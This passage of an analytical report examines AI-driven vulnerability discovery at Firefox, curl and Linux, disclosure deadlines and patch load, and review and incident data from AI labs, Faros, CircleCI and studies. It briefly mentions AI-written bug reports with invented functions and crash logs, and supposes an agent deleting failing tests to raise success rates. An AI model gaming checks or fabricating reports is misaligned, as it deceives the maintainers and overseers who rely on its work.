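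VulnCheck's doubts about the confirmation rate are better founded. The firms confirmed 94.2% of reviewed findings, but that includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix. The rate is a fair measure of whether the model describes real faults, but it overstates how many of the reports are useful.

### Firefox and the argument that bugs are finite

Mozilla fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs in its Firefox 148 browser after a search with Claude Opus 4.6. It then fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 after a search with Mythos Preview, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. That is about twelve times as many, but the searches may have differed in scale as well as in the model used. These findings have all been fixed, while few of the open-source findings have.

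The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, called zero-days (vulnerabilities that defenders don't yet know about) "finite" and said that defenders can "finally find them all." Mozilla also said it hadn't seen any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If AI isn't uncovering a new class of bugs, defenders may have a limited number to fix.

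Firefox has a finite number of vulnerabilities at any moment, but programmers keep adding more, so searches could make it much safer without ever finding them all. Suppose each new release adds 20 vulnerabilities and each search finds and removes a tenth of those present. The number will settle at 200, because a tenth of 200 is 20. If programmers using AI add 40 per release instead, searches will have to remove a fifth each time to keep the number at 200.

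The point about elite researchers is weaker evidence, because it describes only the bugs that Mythos Preview found. Someone who judged Firefox's security by the search with Opus 4.6 would have missed at least 271 vulnerabilities, minus any that programmers added between the two searches.

### False and accurate reports at curl

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes unusually detailed records of the security reports it receives. Six years after the project began paying rewards for vulnerabilities in 2019, Stenberg, posting as bagder, counted 520 reports. Of these, 78 were confirmed vulnerabilities, 104 were ordinary bugs and 11 were "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated reports.

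False AI reports then became much more common. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one that named a nonexistent function and included a made-up record of a crash. In one week of December 2025, the project received twelve reports through HackerOne, a site for reporting vulnerabilities, and confirmed none, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. By then it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

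The quality of reports improved soon afterwards. By April, 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, the same as or slightly above the share before the AI reports arrived, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Stenberg's May post *The pressure*, quoted in Willison (2026), put the rate at more than one a day, four to five times that of 2024. Ending the rewards may have discouraged low-effort fakes, but AI models also improved at about the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

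In November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 reports at once. Stenberg gives the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, and the table compares them with earlier rates.

| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of rewards (520 reports) | 15% | 20% | 65% |
| 2026, before OSS Scanner | 15–16% | about 43% | about 41% |
| OSS Scanner (45 reports) | 11% | 80% | 9% |

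The 2026 row is approximate because the confirmed rate dates from April and the rate for ordinary bugs covers a longer period. "Neither" can include duplicates and behaviour that curl's documentation already describes. It doesn't mean slop, which Stenberg says has been "practically gone" since the spring.

The OSS Scanner results help explain why Anthropic and its critics see the same reports differently. Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described real problems, close to the confirmation rate on Anthropic's dashboard. But curl's maintainers considered only five of them vulnerabilities, all of low severity. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for vulnerabilities, so some of the others might have qualified earlier in the year. One report was completely wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

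Accurate reports can take more work than false ones. Stenberg says assessing each issue takes hours or days, while fixing it is usually quick. The October slides also cite an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. Since late October, they have handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that more people can help, even though this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the flaws.

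### Linux and the total for all software

A new version of the Linux kernel comes out every few months. TechSpot's *AI is finding thousands of bugs in Linux* (2026) reports how many kernel vulnerabilities were listed in the public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue. The number averaged about 500 per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, rose to about 1,000 starting with version 7.0, and passed 1,500 in version 7.2. AI tools found most of the bugs in recent releases.

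The vast majority of the vulnerabilities were low priority or affected obsolete parts of Linux. The maintainers removed some old drivers and an outdated communications system that contained dozens of vulnerabilities. Deleting unused code removes its bugs without anyone having to find them all. The number of security reports rose even faster than the number of vulnerabilities, from two or three a week in 2024 to between five and ten a day in 2026.

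*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of software vulnerabilities published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Anthropic's searches directly account for very few of these. VulnCheck could attribute only 442 of the year's CVE entries, about 0.5%, to the company. Other people's AI searches may explain much of the rise, but so might growth in the amount of software or a greater willingness to publish minor flaws.

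Attacks may not have risen in proportion. VulnCheck knew of attackers using only two of the 442 vulnerabilities. Some attacks go unnoticed, and attackers have had little time to use the newest entries, so the final number could be higher.

### Why the counts can't show how many bugs remain

Carlini and colleagues say that many of the bugs Mythos Preview found are ten or twenty years old. One was in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. A programmer made the mistake in 2003, another change turned it into a vulnerability in 2010, and human reviewers and automated tests had missed it ever since. These finds show that AI can now catch defects that earlier checks missed, but people wrote that code long before coding agents existed, so the finds don't show whether checkers are catching the defects in this year's AI-written code.

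The number of findings also depends on how hard people look. Anthropic could find more bugs by searching twice as many projects, even if the average project had become safer.

Two independent searches can provide a rough estimate of how many vulnerabilities remain unfound. Suppose one search finds 100, another finds 80, and 40 are the same. The second search found 40% of the vulnerabilities from the first, so it may have found 40% of all of them. If 80 is 40% of the total, the total is 200. The two searches found 140 different vulnerabilities between them, which would leave 60.

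But searches that use similar models tend to find the same bugs. If 60 of the bugs were the same, the estimated total would drop to about 133, and with 120 different bugs already found, only 13 would seem to remain. Neither estimate would include a bug that both models cannot recognise. A rise in duplicates can therefore make software look almost free of bugs when the duplicates come from everyone using the same tools.

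### Whether the bugs are running out

There are some signs that the supply of bugs to find is shrinking. Stenberg said in October that new findings tend to be less serious, and he expects their number to fall eventually. curl receives many duplicate reports, and Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that different searchers are increasingly finding the same bugs. Hendrix and Faler cite a November report that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked.

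curl's own history is a reason for caution. Mythos Preview had found only one vulnerability there by May, of low severity. In early June, a Trail of Bits engineer working with OpenAI spent a week on the code and produced 22 issues, only one of which the project had confirmed as a vulnerability by 12 June, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Either result could have suggested that curl was almost free of vulnerabilities.

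Yet by the same date, curl had 18 vulnerabilities pending for its next release. The following two releases fixed nine and 22 more, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026). An Anthropic researcher found one of the 22 with OSS Scanner in September. In rare conditions, it could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. It was only the third high-severity vulnerability curl had published since 2021.

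The number of candidates on Anthropic's dashboard is also rising faster. It grew by about 200 a week between late May and early September, then by about 1,500 a week until early November. Anthropic updates its figures irregularly and may have expanded its searches, so this doesn't prove that bugs are becoming easier to find, but it is evidence against a general shortage of them. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November model is even better at finding vulnerabilities, so it may find bugs in projects that earlier models had already searched.

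Serious bugs that current models can find easily may be getting scarcer in curl and a few other heavily examined projects. There is little evidence that this is happening in software generally. A useful test would be to search the same version of a program with each new model, using the same budget, and see whether each finds fewer new serious bugs than the last.

### Faster patching and the November outages

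Anthropic has responded to the rise in rediscovery by giving maintainers less time to fix vulnerabilities before it publishes them. For reports sent from January 2027, it will normally wait 30 days for high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for others, instead of 90 days for both. The company argues that secrecy offers less protection when others with similar models can find the same bug. But publishing an unpatched flaw also reveals it to attackers who couldn't have found it themselves. The right deadline depends on how often rediscovery happens within a month or two, and Anthropic gave no figure for that.

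Thirty days is short even for a well-run project. curl's maintainers confirmed the high-severity flaw within hours of receiving the report on 15 September. They shortened their release schedule by two weeks and released the fix on 14 October, 29 days after the report. Anthropic said in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably excluded bugs that were still unpatched. The company will allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure.

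Organisations that use the software then have to install more patches. Microsoft fixed 167 flaws in one monthly update in the spring, which was close to a record at the time, and 622 in July. If each patch had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important, an organisation that installed them all would have had a 15% chance of at least one such failure in the spring and 46% in July. Testing each patch first reduces that risk but leaves known vulnerabilities open for longer.

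In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler cite reporting that the rush to patch software might be causing failures. They don't trace any of the five outages to a particular patch, so their evidence only raises a suspicion of a link. Even if a faulty patch caused one, the others could have had unrelated causes.

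## Review load and outcomes in companies and open repositories

Vulnerability counts leave out most of what goes wrong in software, such as a wrong delivery fee or a page that won't load. Evidence on these defects comes mainly from the records that companies and open-source projects keep of reviews, builds and failures.

### What AI laboratories report about their own code

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. After the company introduced its AI reviewer, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%.

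The number of pull requests without substantive comments can rise even when a larger share receives them. Suppose a team goes from opening 100 pull requests a week to 300. At Anthropic's rates, the number with substantive comments would rise from 16 to 162, and the number without them would rise from 84 to 138. Many of those 138 may have nothing wrong with them, but the share of pull requests with comments doesn't show how many.

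The reviewer found an average of 7.5 issues in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of fewer than 50. That is fewer than 7.5 issues per 1,000 lines in the large changes and more than 10 per 1,000 lines in the small ones. The gap could be much wider. If large changes averaged 2,000 lines and small ones 20, the rates would be 3.75 and 25 issues per 1,000 lines, a nearly sevenfold difference.

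Neither rate measures recall, because nobody knows how many issues the changes contained. The reviewer may miss more in large changes, even though Anthropic assigns more agents to them. Large changes may also contain more repetitive code with fewer faults per line. Short changes can be dangerous too. The reviewer flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said they wouldn't have caught it.

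Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but precision could be below 99% because engineers can ignore a bad comment without marking it. At OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments, according to Trębacz and colleagues. Precision there could be higher than that, since an author may agree with a comment but decide that the problem isn't worth fixing. The range of possible values for true precision is wide at both companies.

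Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that fewer merged pull requests later needed bug fixes. They gave no figure or comparison period, and other changes at the company could have contributed. They also warned that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee, in which case a better AI reviewer might lead people to check less themselves.

By September 2026, AI was making 91.3% of Google DeepMind's internal code changes, according to company figures cited in Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese article on self-improving AI. Only 11.9% of pull requests were "fully autonomous", meaning people gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote parts of the code.

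This is evidence that people remain involved in most changes, but it measures how much they direct the agent more than how much they check its code. Someone who gives an agent five instructions may read less of the code than someone who gives it one. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 88.1% would have turned out badly without the extra instructions.

### Faros' records from 4,000 teams

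Companies outside the laboratories publish less about themselves, so the broadest data come from firms that sell them tools. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams over about two years, ending in March 2026. Faros collects records automatically from its customers' task trackers, code repositories and incident systems. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI tool use with its two quarters of highest use.

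| Measure | Kind | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per developer | Output | +33.7% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | Output | +16.2% |
| Lines changed per pull request | Output | +51.3% |
| Median wait for a first review | Queue | +156.6% |
| Median time in review | Queue | +441.5% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | Checking | +31.3% |
| Bugs per pull request | Outcome | +28.7% |
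| Bugs per developer | Outcome | +54% |
| Incidents per month | Outcome | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | Outcome | +242.7% |

An incident is a failure in software that people are using, such as an outage or a security breach. The 31.3% is a relative increase, not the share of changes that go unreviewed, and Faros doesn't give the starting share. If 10% of merges had no review before, about 13% would have none now. If the 31.3% refers to the number of unreviewed merges rather than their share, the share would now be about 11%, because the total number of merges also rose.

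The last row, which Faros emphasises and describes as a more than threefold rise in the chance that a merged change causes an incident, doesn't fit the rest of the table. If incidents rose by 57.9% and merges by 16.2%, incidents per pull request should have risen by about 36%. For them to rise by 242.7%, the number of pull requests would have had to fall by more than half. The figures may come from different groups of companies. Teams with very few incidents at the start may also have had a large effect on the average, because going from one incident per 1,000 pull requests to ten is a 900% rise. Either way, the 57.9% rise in monthly incidents is easier to believe.

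The bug figures are more consistent. A 54% rise in bugs per developer and a 28.7% rise per pull request together imply about 20% more pull requests per developer, close to the 16.2% that Faros measured. The size of pull requests also grew by 51.3%, so the number of bugs per changed line would have fallen by about 15%. Faros says it hasn't yet tested whether larger pull requests account for the rise in bugs and incidents.

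Unlike the study of projects that adopted Cursor, Faros had no comparison group of teams that didn't increase their use of AI. Use of AI generally rose over the two years, so the comparison is partly between earlier and later periods. Growing products, staff changes or better recording of incidents could also have raised the numbers. Faros published only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so its report would omit any quality measure that stayed the same.

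Faros also has a commercial interest. It cautions in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the findings apply to organisations on its platform, and presents its products as a way to manage the risks. CodeRabbit and CircleCI, like Faros, sell tools for checking code or managing its production, so the three companies' interests on this question are much the same. This weakens Osmani's argument in *Agentic Code Review* that such measurements are persuasive because organisations with no shared agenda, some with competing interests, keep getting the same result.

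Faros' 2025 report found that bugs per developer grew by 9% as AI use rose, and its 2026 report found growth of 54%. Osmani also misreads these figures as a rise in the defect rate "from 9% to 54%", but both are growth rates. The two reports covered different sets of teams, so the higher figure in 2026 is weak evidence that the problem is getting worse.

### CircleCI's records of builds and tests

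CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for software teams and calls each run a workflow. Developers usually prepare a change on a feature branch, a separate copy of the code, and then merge it into the main branch that everyone shares. *The 2026 State of Software Delivery*, CircleCI's annual report, analysed 28.7 million workflows from September 2025 and compared the number of daily runs with a year earlier.

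| Team's rank by number of runs | Feature branches | Main branch |
|---|---|---|
| Median | +15.2% | −6.8% |
| Top 10% | +49.3% | +1.0% |
| Top 5% | +85.1% | +26.2% |

CircleCI concluded that most teams are writing more code but struggling to get it into the shared version. That is plausible, but an agent that works in small steps can trigger many workflow runs while preparing a single pull request, just as it can make many commits. The gap between the two columns could therefore widen even if no extra code were waiting for review.

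The success rate for runs on the main branch was 70.8%, the lowest in more than five years. The second-quarter edition of CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) reports a recovery to 76.7%, which reduced the share of failed runs by a fifth. The rate was still lower than in 2023 and 2024, when it was in the mid-80s. The median team had as many runs on its main branch as a year earlier and 7.7% more on feature branches.

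These rates can't show whether more defects are reaching released code. A failed run often means a test caught a defect in time, although tests can also fail for unrelated reasons. A success rate can rise because the code is better or because the tests are weaker, as would happen if an agent deleted every test its code failed.

Teams also took longer to fix failures. The median time to get back to a successful run was 72 minutes, up 13% on the year before, although it fell slightly on the main branch, to 59 minutes. CircleCI thinks developers have more trouble debugging code they didn't write. If so, AI-written code would be slowing work before release.

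The results for the best teams are also hard to interpret. Bowley points out in *More code, less delivery* that the summary data give the top 5% an average run time of six seconds, which is too short to build and test most software. This criticism applies only if the fastest teams are also the busiest. In that case, many of their runs may be trivial checks, and the 26.2% growth would be poor evidence that they have worked out how to validate AI-written code.

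The second-quarter edition introduced a "merge efficiency ratio", the number of feature-branch runs for each run on the main branch. The median team's ratio was 3.9, and the average for the 20 organisations with the most main-branch runs was 1.3. CircleCI treats a low ratio as efficient, but testing less before merging would also lower it. About a third of the 20 organisations' runs come from schedules and other triggers rather than new code, and any on the main branch also lower the ratio.

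CircleCI sells a product it calls "autonomous validation" and recommends it in the annual edition. The consultancy Thoughtworks sponsored that edition, according to CircleCI's *The new reality of software delivery*.

### How reviewers divide their attention

Faros found that the average pull request edited 59.7% more files when teams used AI heavily. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) suggests how this could affect human review. Across 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 open-source projects, each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a review comment by about 8.7%.

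The effect compounds. Suppose each file in a two-file pull request has a 30% chance of getting a comment.

| Files in pull request | Chance that a given file gets a comment | Expected files with comments |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 17% | 1.7 |
| 20 | 8% | 1.5 |

In this example, reviewers comment on about as many files in a 20-file change as in a 10-file one, so they give the larger change almost no additional attention. A comment is only a rough sign of attention, though, because a reviewer may read a file carefully and find nothing to say.

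The order of files can also affect whether reviewers find bugs. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment with 106 participants in which reviewers were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last. GitHub lists files alphabetically, so a file's name can affect how well people check it. In the 182 projects, however, a file's position was only weakly related to later bug fixes.

#### Why mid-sized changes had the fewest latent bugs

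Rahman and colleagues also looked for latent bugs, defects that got past review. They counted a file as having one if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix to that file. They identified fixes by words such as "fix", "error" or "crash" in the developer's description. For instance, if a developer edits the shop's delivery file and the next pull request to change it has the description "fix free delivery", the earlier review counts as having missed a bug.

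By this measure, more than 60% of files in pull requests of two or three files had a latent bug. The rate fell to 35.1% at ten files and rose back above 59% at 20 or more. The researchers suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context and very large ones spread their attention too thinly.

There are good reasons to doubt that ten-file changes are the safest. The percentages cover only files that someone later changed again, so they are much higher than the share of all files with bugs. The next fix to a file may repair a fault that existed long before the reviewed change. The comparison also doesn't adjust for differences between projects, so one project with many routine ten-file updates could lower the rate at that size. Rahman and colleagues don't recommend a universal ideal size. On CRBugBench, AI reviewers did better on smaller changes.

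The files that later needed fixes had 17% higher odds of having received comments during review, after adjusting for the number of files. Reviewers seem to have some sense of which files are risky, but their comments often don't prevent the next bug. This is another reason to be careful with figures like Anthropic's rise from 16% to 54%.

#### Comments about code outside the change

Some reviews depend on knowing the rest of a project. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer who told an agent that its documentation should instead recommend a function already defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. Farrag used a program to search for references like this in 92,042 human comments on agents' pull requests, from 2,034 GitHub repositories, and found them in 6.5% of the comments.

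The odds of such a reference were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. If the rate were 6.5% in one repository, it would be about 8.6% in a repository ten times as large. Most of the rise occurred between small repositories and those with a few thousand files, and the trend among larger ones was unclear. Farrag's program tended to miss references, so the true rates are probably higher.

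Farrag found a similar pattern in pull requests without signs of AI from the same repositories, with no robust difference between the two groups. Agents therefore don't seem to need this kind of help much more than people do. But many of the agents' pull requests came from the accounts of developers who already knew the project, and those developers may have corrected some problems before anyone else saw the code.

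The study counts only what reviewers noticed, so it misses cases where a reviewer didn't know that a useful function existed elsewhere. As agents make repositories larger, reviewers may need to know more about distant code and may also find it harder to keep up with that code. The study's data would not show the second effect.

### How people check code they believe AI wrote

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Labels attributed some sections to CodeForgeAI, a fictional AI tool, but people had written all the code before ChatGPT existed. Some participants saw a section with the label and others saw it without, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from the quality of the code.

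People spent longer looking at code with the label. The difference was negligible for very short sections but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a 25-line section. Their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading. Many participants said in interviews that they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but the recordings showed only that they had spent more time on it.

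The extra time may still have been useful. Khojah and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs. In their own study, they planted faults in the files to make the task realistic but didn't measure how many the participants found. Participants had up to ten minutes for a file of about 77 lines, while a developer with a queue of long pull requests may not be able to give each one 60% more attention.

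Twelve of the 32 participants applied different criteria to the labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to expect correct logic and poor style, so they concentrated on style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. A team whose reviewers all trust AI could therefore miss logic errors. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their reviews, some by checking the code against it. Attaching the prompt to a pull request would take a team almost no effort.

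*Balancing AI tensions*, a survey-based report from Google's DORA programme on software delivery, finds that developers often use the time they save writing code to prompt the AI and check its output. One developer felt somewhat more productive but was spending "more time babysitting the AI".

People are a good source on whether their work has become more tiring or where their time seems to go, but they don't know how many bugs they missed. They may also misjudge their own behaviour, as participants in the eye-tracking study did, or the security of their code, as in the experiment by Perry and colleagues.

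Faros makes a similar argument to explain why it disagrees with DORA. DORA's 2025 survey found that good engineering practices protect teams from the drawbacks of AI, while Faros found that strong and weak organisations declined alike. Both could be right, because Faros measured percentage changes. If incidents rise from 2 to 3 a month at a strong company and from 20 to 30 at a weak one, incidents have risen by 50% at both, but the strong company still has far fewer.

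### Whether more defects are escaping

Much of the evidence that people cite for a decline in quality is about review queues. Defects in a pull request that is still waiting for review haven't reached anyone yet. Long queues could let more defects through if reviewers rush or teams merge without review, but a longer review can also be more careful. The 441.5% increase in review time that Faros reported is compatible with either.

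Faros has the most extensive of the measurements that relate more directly to defects. Bugs per developer and incidents per month both rose by more than half, and the share of tasks that teams reopened after marking them complete rose by 12.6%. OpenAI, by contrast, reported fewer follow-up fixes, but it gave no numbers and is a single company with an unusually strong AI reviewer. The total number of escaped defects probably rose among Faros' customers, but how much of the rise AI caused is unknown.

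It is also unclear whether the checks got worse. Under the formula for escaped defects, the 28.7% rise in bugs per pull request could come entirely from more defects in each change or entirely from lower recall. If a team's checks used to catch 80% of defects, a fall to about 74% would be enough to cause the rise. Since pull requests were 51.3% larger, the simplest explanation is that each one contained more defects because it contained more code.

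Some defects may not have shown up yet. In the roughly 10% of Faros' data that included releases, teams released software about 12% less often when they used AI heavily, and merged code can't cause an incident until it is released. Bugs in released code can also take months or years to appear, so recent code will tend to look better than it is.

Faros' data also reflects an earlier way of working, in which AI agents independently opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests it covers. By September 2026, agents started more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub. Anthropic's review figures are from March, before its merges surged. Companies where agents now start most changes could have a quite different rate of escaped defects, either higher or lower.
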